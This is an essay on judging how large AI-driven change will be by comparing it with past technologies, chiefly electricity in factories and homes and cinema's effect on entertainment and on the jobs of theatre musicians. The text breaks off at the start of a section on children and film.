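# Technological change since the late nineteenth century as a guide to how large AI-driven change will be

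## What it means to judge AI by earlier technologies

People who want to know how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world often look to the technologies that arrived between the late nineteenth century and the Moon landing of 1969: electricity, cinema, cars, radio, television, aviation and spaceflight. One person could live through all of these changes. In *The limits to productivity growth are set only by the limits to human inventiveness*, the British economist John Kay (2016) gives the example of a woman born under Benjamin Disraeli, prime minister until 1880, and still alive under Edward Heath, prime minister from 1970. She saw cars and aircraft replace horse-drawn transport, and she saw the arrival of electric light, indoor plumbing and colour television. Doctors could do little for anyone when she was born, but by her old age they could cure most infectious diseases.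 Kay was summarising the economist Robert Gordon, who calls 1870 to 1970 the "special century" of American growth.

The question is whether AI will change life less than dozens of inventions together did over roughly ninety years, about as much, or more. A new technology could matter as much as the car or the radio and still fall far short of that combined effect.

Another way to gauge change is to ask how strange a home from one date would seem to a visitor from another. The economist Paul Krugman applied this test to his own kitchen in 2011, and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed it in Marginal Revolution's *The Kitchen Test* (2011). Krugman wrote that the kitchen's owners in 1957 had no microwave but lived much as he did. In 1918, a horse-drawn wagon brought ice for the icebox and there were no regular radio programmes. He concluded that American life changed immensely more between 1918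 and 1957 than in the longer period since. In an earlier conversation with the novelist Charles Stross, quoted in Athwart History's *Krugman and Stross* (2009), he had placed the biggest change before 1909, saying that a visitor from the 1950s might just manage in a kitchen of 1909 but one from 1909 would be helpless in a kitchen of 1859.

In Noahpinion's *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (2023), the economist Noah Smith quotes Krugman's 2011 passage but thinks the kitchen is the wrong place to look for change. He notes that in 1990, when he was a child, drivers could get badly lost, anyone curious about the Matterhorn had to find an encyclopedia or a library, and couples mostly met through friends or work. Smith counts changes in habits where Krugman counted appliances, and neither has a unit for adding them up. Phil (2014), a contributor to the statistician Andrew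 Gelman's blog, agrees with Krugman's reading of the century but admits that he cannot think of a way to weigh wireless internet access against a household's first telephone. By the end of 2012, Krugman's own view of the future had shifted, and in *Is Growth Over?* (2012) he called Gordon's pessimism about technology wrong.

### Forecasting from a class of past cases

Psychologists have a more disciplined version of this habit of looking backwards. Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes how he came upon it. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would still take. The guesses clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar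 teams had fared from the same point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed between seven and ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Yet his own guess, minutes earlier, had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on, the book took eight more years, and no school ever used it.

Fox's other teams formed a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes can be used to forecast it. Taking the outside view means forecasting from those outcomes without considering the details of the new case. The team's first guesses came from the inside view, based on how many chapters remained and how long the first two had taken. Kahneman treats the outside view as a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case. He says that its accuracy in this instance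 was a fluke. He argues for the method because a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and here it showed that two years was far off.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes how he and others turned the idea into a procedure for building projects. The British government adopted the procedure in 2004 for large transport schemes. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 major projects, found that average overruns fell from 38% to 5% after the method was introduced. However, planners who simply raise their budgets will also report smaller overruns.

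A forecast based on past cases needs a rule for choosing the cases, an outcome measured in each one, and a reason to think that the new case resembles them. Comparisons between AI and earlier technologies tend to be weak on all three.

Electricity, cars and television come to mind because they succeeded, so a forecaster who compares AI only with famous technologies assumes from the start that AI will become one. Fox's list, by contrast, included the teams that gave up, and without them he would have missed the 40% chance of failure. Flyvbjerg also asks for a class broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough for its members to be comparable, and seven technologies are too few to show how often a one-in-fifty outcome occurs.

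Change is easier to measure than the kitchen test suggests, because historians can count what homes contained. Gordon (2016), in *The end of economic growth*, reports that by 1940 about 94% of American urban homes had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had indoor flush toilets and 56% had refrigerators. With counts like these, historians can track the share of households that had each technology instead of relying on an impression of strangeness. The counts don't show how much a refrigerator matters compared with a flush toilet.

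Most comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are vaguest about why the two should be similar. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new...*, complain that people who call AI a new printing press, or the new electricity, seldom say which property they have in mind. The printing press could stand for the scale on which texts circulated, the weakening of old authorities over knowledge, or the speed of cultural change, and each has different implications for AI. The paper distinguishes consequences that follow from the mechanism itself from those that also depend on institutions and choices. Printing thousands of identical copies follows from how a press works, but splitting the Catholic Church also took movements to translate scripture and local princes willing to protect them. A forecaster who uses the Reformation as a precedent therefore has to show that the institutions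 are similar as well as the technologies.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both limits matter for AI. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, accepts that it is odd to use history to judge something that has never existed before, but answers that the past two centuries contain many radical technologies, each new in its day. He warns against relying on electrification alone, and would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by any radical new technology, and to the information technology boom, which petered out early. Which reference class suits AI best is still disputed.

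### Invention, product and diffusion

Even when two people agree on the class, they can get different answers from it if they date the start of a technology differently. Kay argues that adoption is speeding up. He writes that Benjamin Franklin discovered electricity in 1752 and Richard Trevithick drove a steam car in 1801, yet most households got electricity and cars only towards the end of the special century. By contrast, 1.5 billion smartphones were in use nine years after the first went on sale in 2007. But Franklin's date marks a scientific discovery and Trevithick's a working prototype, while 2007 marks a commercial product built on decades of earlier work in radio and computing. The contrast shrinks if we count from a later date for electricity. By Gordon's figures, no American household had wiring in 1880 and nearly every urban one had it in 1940. Those sixty years are still longer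 than the smartphone took, but much shorter than the roughly two centuries counted from Franklin's discovery.

Invention here means getting something to work for the first time. A product is a version that people can buy and use, and diffusion is the technology's later spread through a population or an economy. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, observe that invention often looks like a single jump and diffusion like a slow, continuous process, and that diffusion rather than invention sets the pace of economic growth. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give a current example. AI can immediately make it cheaper for an entrepreneur to write software, but before a working prototype becomes a business, someone still has to find out whether customers want it, make it reliable, obtain approvals and arrange distribution.

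*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and staff then checked, applies a similar division to forecasts of AI. It distinguishes between a capability existing somewhere, usually inside the company that built it, being used in widespread products, and measurably affecting society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 could therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues add that the long gaps between these stages in the past may not recur with AI, because software can reach users almost instantly and capable systems might help with their own deployment.

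Diffusion usually follows S-curve. Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy* describes the shape: plot current use as a share of eventual use, and it starts low, climbs at an increasing rate, passes a turning point and then slows as it nears its limit. The whole course can take months or many years. In its simplest mathematical form, the logistic curve, the share of eventual users who have adopted by year *t* is

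s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half its final level and *r* sets the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*r* years, which is 22 years when *r* is 0.2 and a little over four when *r* is 1. At the bottom of the curve, growth is almost indistinguishable from an exponential with no ceiling. Early figures can therefore tell a forecaster how fast a technology is spreading while saying very little about where it will stop. The same difficulty arises with performance, such as the speed of a vehicle, which often follows an S-curve too.

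How far a technology's effects reach also depends on what other people can build with it. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The idea comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which defines the last condition more exactly as making research and development more productive in the industries that use the technology. Its examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Electricity easily meets the definition, but cinema does not, because studios sold films mainly to audiences and few other industries used them as an input. Only some of the technologies people usually compare with AI are therefore general-purpose.

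*AI and the Economy* (2026) says AI has all three properties of a general purpose technology and infers that its indirect effects may be much larger than its immediate ones. The inference is reasonable, but the label is less informative than it seems. The category is loosely defined; the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering alongside steam and electricity. The definition also doesn't specify how fast or how large the effects must be. A technology could meet every condition whether it added half a percentage point to growth or multiplied growth by ten.

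### What "how large" can mean

The size of a change can refer to growth in output, to change in daily life, or to change in who holds power.

Output is the easiest to quantify. If output per head grows at a yearly rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years and rises about sevenfold in a century. Cowen expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect, so that growth rises only from about 2% to about 2.5% a year, according to a talk description reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits think it will* (2026). Hardly anyone would notice the difference over a few years, but over a century output per head would rise nearly twelvefold instead of sevenfold.

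At the other extreme is explosive growth, in which the whole economy grows at about ten times the recent rate, commonly put at 30% a year or more. At 30% a year, output per head would double in under three years and rise sevenfold in about seven and a half, compared with a century at 2%. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often define "transformative AI" by a tenfold acceleration of this kind. If output is the measure, this would be a larger change than the one in Kay's imagined life, even if AI didn't match each of the inventions in it.

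Writing about AI in *Technology and Social Change*, Krugman (2026) argues that a technology can change where people live, how they work and how they deal with one another even when its contribution to output looks modest. Smith goes further and suggests that smartphones may have lowered measured productivity by distracting people at work, even as they changed how people spend their days. Output figures also leave out some of the greatest gains. A reviewer of Gordon's book in The New York Review of Books points out that the standard measures exclude improvements in health and life expectancy. By Gordon's account, an American newborn could expect to live to 45 at the start of the century he studies and to 72 at its end.

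AI's effect on power is another separate question. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen lists two features of the world he has lived in, American dominance and the absence of truly radical technological change, and predicts that AI will end at least the latter. A country might keep its lead through a technological upheaval, or lose it in a period of little invention. Power can also shift before a technology spreads. Sarma and colleagues observe that dangerous capabilities can matter before many people have access to them, and a weapon or surveillance method held by one government may add almost nothing to economic output. Historians have no agreed unit for measuring shifts in power, so power is the hardest of these outcomes to forecast from a reference class.

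The forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions in ten levels by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, for technologies of the decade, electricity is at level 8, for those of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, for those of the millennium. Level 10 is for events comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports where a standing panel of AI experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected AI to rank by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That implies a chance of about 70% that AI will at least equal electricity and about 35% that it will surpass it. Among the experts who had also answered nine months earlier, the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome had grown from 38% to 53%. The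 scale does not separate effects on output, daily life and power, so two experts who both chose level 8 may have expected quite different changes.

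## Electricity in factories and homes, and the long wait for productivity

Electricity, the example for level 8 on Silver's scale, took decades to raise American productivity. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built his first generating stations in 1881, and manufacturers were running machines on electric motors by 1883. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and others who expect AI to pay off slowly, often cite this forty-year delay. The strength of the precedent depends on how well the delay can be explained and how good the evidence is that electricity caused the 1920s surge.

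### From one large motor to many small ones

A typical factory of the early 1880s had a single source of power, a steam engine or a water wheel. It turned a line shaft, a metal rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from those to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafting turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. When a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

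The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. The owners could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the machinery on the mill floor ran as before.

During the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which a separate motor turned a short shaft for each group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A manager could shut down one workshop while the others ran, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Builders could add wings at right angles to the main building, because no belt had to carry power around the corner. Factories typically burned 20 to 25% less coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving lowered total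 costs by less than 1%.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. Together, these motors needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor, because each had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load and the machines in a group seldom peaked together. But unit drive also removed the overhead shafts, so owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes anywhere, let in daylight, and add a department without stopping the rest of the plant. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that firms could spread production along a single storey, so materials moved faster and doubled back less.

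In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive and gained 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were early enthusiasts reporting to engineering societies, so an average factory would probably have gained less. Most factories did not try it for another two decades. Devine finds engineers still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

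### The surge of the 1920s

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in The New York Times Book Review that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, or electric generator. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

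| Year | Electric share of power driving factory machinery | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | just over 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose by almost fifty percentage points, while output per hour rose by 28%. Over the next ten years, the share rose by only half as much, but output per hour rose by 72%. Factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work.

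Economists also measure total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. David and Wright report that it grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, so a boom in one industry, such as cars, cannot explain the acceleration.

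David (2000) notes in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a cost-saving technology adds most to total factor productivity growth after it has passed the halfway point of its diffusion. Adoption on a logistic curve is fastest at halfway, but the contribution to growth peaks slightly later because average costs have already fallen, so each further saving is a larger proportion of what remains. If a new method cuts costs by 30%, its contribution peaks when about 54% of production uses it. American factories reached that level of electrification around 1919.

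### Physical and organisational causes of delay

Part of the delay was physical, because cheap grid power was scarce before the First World War. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity the factories generated themselves; by 1919, 57% ran on electricity bought from utilities. Steam turbines had made large power stations cheaper to run, and alternating current had made it economical to send power over long distances. Machine tools also had to change. In 1901 toolmakers still designed most of them for belts and pulleys, and a 1928 textbook described built-in motors as only a trend.

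David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s largely to the unprofitability of replacing factories that still worked. The speed of electrification therefore depended on how often owners built new plants, and many did so during the investment boom of the 1920s.

Other causes were organisational. In the early 1890s most manufacturers saw electricity as a way to bring power to a factory, and few considered using it to distribute power inside one. Once they did, they had to work out new layouts, divide the work among specialised departments and reassign jobs. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering free of charge, because customers needed help to use the motors well. Another cause was political, as utilities could build regional networks only after they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns.

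With electricity, physical and organisational delays are hard to separate, because a new layout usually needed a new building. Computers are a useful comparison because an office can install them without moving a wall. David's 2000 paper describes how large firms in the 1980s used many of their new personal computers as terminals for their old mainframes. Staff produced better-looking documents and more reports, but work passed between people much as before. He likens this to group drive, which also added new equipment to an old system. The comparison suggests that organisational delay can last for years without any physical obstacle, though David does not estimate how much productivity these firms lost as a result.

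### Homes and farms

Electricity also took decades to reach most homes. The share of American homes with electric service rose from 3% in 1899 to about 8% in 1907, 35% in 1920, 68% in 1930, 79% in 1940 and 94% in 1950, according to the Census Bureau's historical series. Adoption followed a fast S-curve in the towns and a much later one in the countryside. In 1930, about 85% of nonfarm homes had electricity, compared with roughly 10% of farms.

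Farms waited mainly because private utilities saw little profit in running miles of line to a handful of customers. In 1935 the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made cheap loans, mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up to build their own lines. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and more than three-quarters by 1950, though the technology had changed much less since 1935 than the financing had.

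Productivity figures are a poor measure of what households gained. David and Wright mention the switch from gas lamps to electric light, which made homes safer without adding to measured output.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains in general terms why productivity often disappoints when a general-purpose technology arrives. To use the technology well, firms have to invest in new procedures, training and ways of organising work. National statistics count a new machine as investment, but not most of this spending. They include the labour that goes into reorganising but not the assets it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build these assets, and it grows too fast later, when the assets start to raise output. Plotted over time, it dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

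Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, or $10 million in total. For two years, the owner has ten of them redesign the layout, rewrite procedures and train the others. Production falls to $9 million a year, and measured output per worker drops by 10% to $90,000. If statisticians counted the reorganisation as an investment worth the $1 million of goods forgone each year, output would still be $10 million and productivity would be unchanged. In the third year the ten return to production, and the new layout raises everyone's output by a fifth, to $120,000. Official figures show productivity rising by 33%, from $90,000 to $120,000, although the true rise is 20%, from $100,000.

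Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2004 would have been 11.3% above the official level if the statistics had counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware, software and research. The version of their paper published in 2021, which counts only the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, puts the gap at 15.9% by the end of 2017, thirty years after Solow's remark.

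The history of electrification fits the J-curve only loosely. Output per hour in manufacturing grew slowly but never dipped. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919 and then rose by 52% in the 1920s, which looks more like a J. But much of that fall came before 1899, when factories had few electric motors, so electrification cannot have caused most of it. The theory is also hard to use for forecasting, because during the dip a firm that is reorganising successfully can report the same figures as one that is wasting its money.

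### How much of the surge was electrical

David (1990) linked about half of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing total factor productivity to the growing use of motors on the factory floor. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015) found a smaller role for electricity in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They rebuilt the productivity estimates for 1899 to 1941 with better data on workers' education and repeated David's statistical analysis. Electrical equipment, including its indirect effects on the firms that used it, accounted for 28% of manufacturing total factor productivity growth in the 1920s.

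David was explaining the acceleration in productivity growth, while Bakker and colleagues were explaining all of the growth. They still disagree about its source. David and Wright compare the growth of the 1920s to yeast, because one technology raised productivity in every industry at once. Bakker and colleagues think it was more like mushrooms, with many unrelated improvements that happened to be widespread. Both estimates compare industries that electrified at different rates, so they could miss gains from better factory layouts that didn't vary with the number of motors. Even so, forecasters who credit electricity with the entire surge are claiming more than David did.

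David and Wright themselves give much of the credit to the labour market. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war and then new laws ended this, and after 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use each worker better, and motors and new buildings were making that easier at the same time.

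Local conditions affected both how quickly factories electrified and how much their productivity grew. British factories were about as fully electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the war but well below the 5.3% in American manufacturing in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American employers benefited from a supply of high-school graduates who could learn new routines quickly, while British training was in decline. Japan started later but had electrified its factories more completely than the United States by 1930. Many of its small workshops mechanised for the first time with electric motors, so they had no steam equipment to scrap. The American wait was long partly because the United States went first and already had so many steam-powered factories.

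### Steam, computers and the length of the wait

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts compared steam in Britain with electricity and computers in the United States. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports that he found steam's effect to be smaller and slower than historians had believed, with gains only after 1830, more than a century after Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. Computers brought gains unusually fast by comparison, and in Crafts's view, the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much of them so soon.

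Studies like this use growth accounting, which weights the growth in one kind of capital per hour worked by that capital's share of income, then adds the productivity gains of the industry that makes the equipment. Bakker and colleagues quote the results for American business from 1995 to 2004. Information technology contributed about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, while other capital and productivity gains elsewhere contributed 1.3. The boom began within a decade of Solow's remark, and part of the paradox was a delay in measurement. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, points out in *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) that officials could not see the boom in the data arriving in 1995 and 1996, and that later revisions dated the acceleration to before 1995.

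David tried to show that computers had nevertheless spread at about the same pace as factory motors. In his 2000 paper, the share of motors on the factory floor grew 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share of business equipment grew 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. The match is weaker than it looks because the computer data ended in 1992, and David extended them to 1997 at the slower pace of their last two years. From 1979 to 1992, the computer share rose from 0.56% to 18.4%, or about 31% a year.

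The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had also fallen far faster than electricity prices, which would make electricity's timescale irrelevant. David cited estimates that the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, not much faster than the 7.0% for electricity between 1899 and 1948. Triplett thought the computer figure was too low, and electricity prices fell by only 1.3% a year in the decade from 1892, which David considered the comparable stage. David argued more convincingly that price did not set the pace, because in both cases firms had to change many other things around the new machine. He also warned that numerical similarities between the two histories were probably coincidental, and that nobody could predict the future path of computers from that of the dynamo.

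Forecasters who apply the electrical precedent to AI can reach very different dates. Roots of Progress (2024) counts about fifty years from the invention of practical electric motors to the transformation of factories, and guesses that AI will also need decades. Daly starts with Michael Faraday's experiments around 1830, which makes the wait nearly a century, but she dates AI from the 1940s and 1950s, so on her count most of the wait may already be over. She also compares a bank that uses AI to check loan documents, but leaves the rest of the process alone, to a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept its drive shafts.

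## Cinema and the mechanisation of entertainment

Electric motors eventually raised productivity in almost every branch of manufacturing, but cinema, which arrived at about the same time, transformed a single industry. Before film, performers could entertain only the people in the hall with them. At nineteen, the comedian Charlie Chaplin played three London music halls a night, with a private bus to carry his company between them. In *Time and Productivity Growth in Services*, the economic historian Gerben Bakker (2009) treats this as the most an entertainer could manage in an evening. Barely five years later, Chaplin's films were showing in thousands of venues every night. His pay rose from $150 a week in 1913 to $10,000 in 1916, but this increase reflected only a small part of the gain in efficiency.

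Film turned a live service into a product that could be copied. Actors performed once, and any number of cinemas could show the result. A small town saw the same cast and sets as New York, and studios could sell the performance abroad. Economists call such a product non-rival, because one audience can watch it without leaving less for others. A live show is rival, since a company playing in Boston cannot play in Chicago the same night.

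### From fairground novelty to weekly habit

In the early 1890s Thomas Edison introduced coin-operated machines that showed a film to one viewer at a time. The Lumière brothers projected films to a paying audience in December 1895. For the next ten years, people mostly saw films at fairs, in travelling tents or between variety acts.

According to Bakker's *The Economic History of the International Film Industry*, the total length of new film released in the United States grew from 38,000 feet in 1897 to two million in 1910 and twenty million in 1920. Growth was much slower between 1898 and 1906 than before or after. A forecaster in 1904 could reasonably have grouped cinema with skating rinks and bowling alleys, whose boom soon faded. The lasting expansion began with the nickelodeons, small permanent cinemas that charged five or ten cents and spread across the country between 1905 and 1907.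 By 1909, cinemas supplied about half of Boston's theatre seats. But a film cost ten cents and an opera two dollars, so cinemas would have taken only about 15% of ticket revenue if every seat in the city had been sold.

After the mid-1910s, long feature films with famous stars replaced programmes of short ones. Average weekly attendance in the United States rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in Allegro, the magazine of the New York musicians' union. In the Census Bureau's historical series, attendance fell to 60 million in the worst years of the Depression and returned to 90 million between 1946 and 1948. These are rough industry estimates, but they suggest that cinema-going per head peaked in 1930, when weekly attendance equalled about 73% of the population, compared with about 64% in 1946.

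Attendance then fell to about 60 million a week in 1950 and 40 million in 1960. Television was not the only cause, since only about 9% of American homes had a set in 1950. Bakker also points to the young couples who moved to new suburbs after the war and wanted entertainment at home, which at first meant radio. In Britain, where suburbs and television both spread later, admissions fell about ten years later than in America. Cinema survived as a smaller business. Inflation-adjusted American box-office revenue stopped falling in the mid-1950s and stayed roughly level for forty years.

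### Measuring an hour of entertainment

Statisticians often measure the output of a service by the labour that goes into it, which cannot show a rise in productivity. Bakker (2009) instead counts spectator-hours. One spectator-hour is one person watching for one hour, whether they are watching an opera or a film. He compares 1900, just before cinema took off, with 1938, when sound films had replaced most live acts but television had not yet arrived.

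Americans bought 249 million spectator-hours of entertainment in 1900 and about 7 billion in 1938, an increase of 9.2% a year. Growth in capital, hours worked and workers' education accounts for 3.3 percentage points of this. The remaining 5.9 points are growth in total factor productivity, which was faster than in any other industry with good records over the same period. Output per hour worked grew by about 7.5% a year, from 1.3 spectator-hours in 1900 to 19.5 in 1938. The price of a spectator-hour fell by five-sixths after inflation. An average worker had to work for more than two hours to buy an hour of entertainment in 1900, but for less than ten minutes in 1938.

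Bakker estimates the industry's contribution to national growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of the economy. In 1900 spectator entertainment made up 0.44% of gross domestic product (GDP), so productivity growth of 5.9% a year added about 0.026 percentage points to national growth. The industry's rising share of GDP added 0.011 points, and extra capital and the movement of resources into a more productive industry added about 0.006. Together these added 0.043 points a year, or 1.9% of American economic growth between 1900 and 1938. By the same kind of accounting, railways added about 0.27 points a year to British growth between 1830 and 1870, including the value of the time passengers saved.

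The productivity estimate depends heavily on how output is measured. If Bakker values output by ticket prices relative to other prices, total factor productivity grows by only 0.9% a year. Counting every hour of entertainment equally is hard to justify when some people in Boston in 1909 paid twenty times as much for an opera ticket as for a film. But counting hours also leaves out improvements in films and in the comfort of cinemas. The conclusion about the national economy holds either way, because a lower productivity estimate would make cinema's contribution even smaller.

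Bakker also calculates that providing live entertainment for all the hours people spent watching films in 1938 would have cost almost $2 billion more, or 2.2% of GDP. This is an upper limit, since people would have bought far fewer hours at live prices. Even so, it is only about as large as one year's ordinary economic growth.

Cinema changed leisure much more than it changed household budgets. People who went to shows spent 0.7% of their leisure time at them in 1900 and 3.1% in 1938, while the share of their wages that went on tickets fell slightly. Falling prices kept the industry small in money terms, and the length of the day limited how much more people could watch. In *How Motion Pictures Industrialized Entertainment*, Bakker (2012) adapts Solow's remark about computers and suggests that an observer might have seen motion pictures everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

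Likewise, if AI does to illustration or translation what film did to variety theatre, the effect on national output will depend on those trades' share of the economy, which may shrink as prices fall. Large effects on growth would require AI to raise productivity in many industries, or in a few very large ones.

### The musicians who lost their jobs

Silent films needed live music. According to Allegro, about 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas in 1926, some in large orchestras and others as solo organists. That August, Warner Brothers presented *Don Juan* with recorded music, and films with speech followed in 1927. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) reported that only 140 sound machines were in operation in August 1927, but 1,300 cinemas had sound equipment by January 1929, and 13,128 of the country's 21,993 cinemas had it two years later.

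Cinemas could convert to sound much faster than factories could electrify because they did not have to rebuild. Time's *Music* (1929) put the wages of a fifteen-piece orchestra at $46,800 a year and the price of sound equipment for a large cinema at no more than $15,500. On those figures, a large cinema that dismissed its whole orchestra could recover the cost of the equipment in about four months, ignoring running costs.

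The Bureau used a tax that the American Federation of Musicians levied on its members' earnings to measure the job losses. In the year to mid-1929, 19,780 theatre musicians paid the tax. Two years later 9,795 did, a fall of about half. The true loss may have been larger, because many small-town musicians did not belong to the union. But the Depression began in the middle of this period, and some musicians would have lost their jobs anyway.

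The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) made a second study, in Washington, D.C., to separate the effect of sound films from that of the Depression. It believed the Depression had affected Washington less than any other city of its size. Every cinema there had installed sound by the middle of 1930. Cinemas for white audiences dismissed 108 of their 178 musicians, and those for Black audiences dismissed 21 of 23. The dismissals all came in October 1930, when a new agreement between the musicians' union and the cinema owners took effect. Three large theatres that also staged variety acts kept 61 of their 78 musicians, while the smallest cinemas kept none.

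The Bureau then looked for 101 of the white musicians who had lost their places:

| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| No job, supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Only 30 of the 101 were known to be earning money from music, and most of those had only part-time work. Radio stations were hiring more musicians, but the Bureau could not tell whether the new hires had lost cinema jobs or already had work elsewhere.

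Sound also created jobs, though probably fewer than cinema owners said. The five large cinema chains told the Bureau that they and other cinemas had hired more projectionists than the roughly 10,000 musicians they had dismissed. But the projectionists' union, which also included stagehands and studio mechanics, had grown by fewer than 8,000 members since 1926. In Washington the number of projectionists barely changed, although 34 assistants earning about $15 a week became full operators on at least $40. Few musicians could have benefited, because the new jobs went to people already in the projection trade.

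The musicians' union fought the change from the start. *Labor Troubles*, a history of the period, describes strikes in St. Louis, Des Moines, Omaha and Chicago. In St. Louis, one cinema agreed to keep seven musicians on a full week's pay for playing two or three minutes between films. Such agreements delayed dismissals for a season or two, but owners cut their orchestras as the contracts expired.

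The union also appealed to the public. In 1930 it formed the Music Defense League, which spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. One advertisement showed a robot plucking a harp while a dog howled beside it. Time's *Music* reported that it ran in some 600 newspapers. Audiences kept going to sound films. The New York branch picketed cinemas in 1936 and 1937, but it failed to win the national union's support and gave up in July 1937.

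Some contemporary estimates of the job losses were far too high. In May 1929 *Time* reported that sound films had put 35,000 musicians out of work, but by the union's own count, cinemas had never employed that many. *Labor Troubles* traces the same figure to a rival musicians' organisation, at a time when the main union counted 3,000 unemployed. In July 1931 Britain's Minister of Labour told Parliament that she had no information on how many of the country's 4,478 registered unemployed musicians had lost work because of talking films (Hansard, 1931).

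About half of the people in one occupation lost their jobs within two years, but they were only about one in 5,000 American workers. Even without the Depression, a forecaster watching national unemployment would have missed these losses.

### Children, films and the production code

Public alarm about cinema's influence on children led to one of the first large research programmes on a mass medium. Between 1929 and 1932, the Payne Fund, a private foundation, paid psychologists, sociologists and education researchers to study children and films. William Short, who organised the project, already wanted stricter control of films. The researchers published their results in a series of books starting in 1933.

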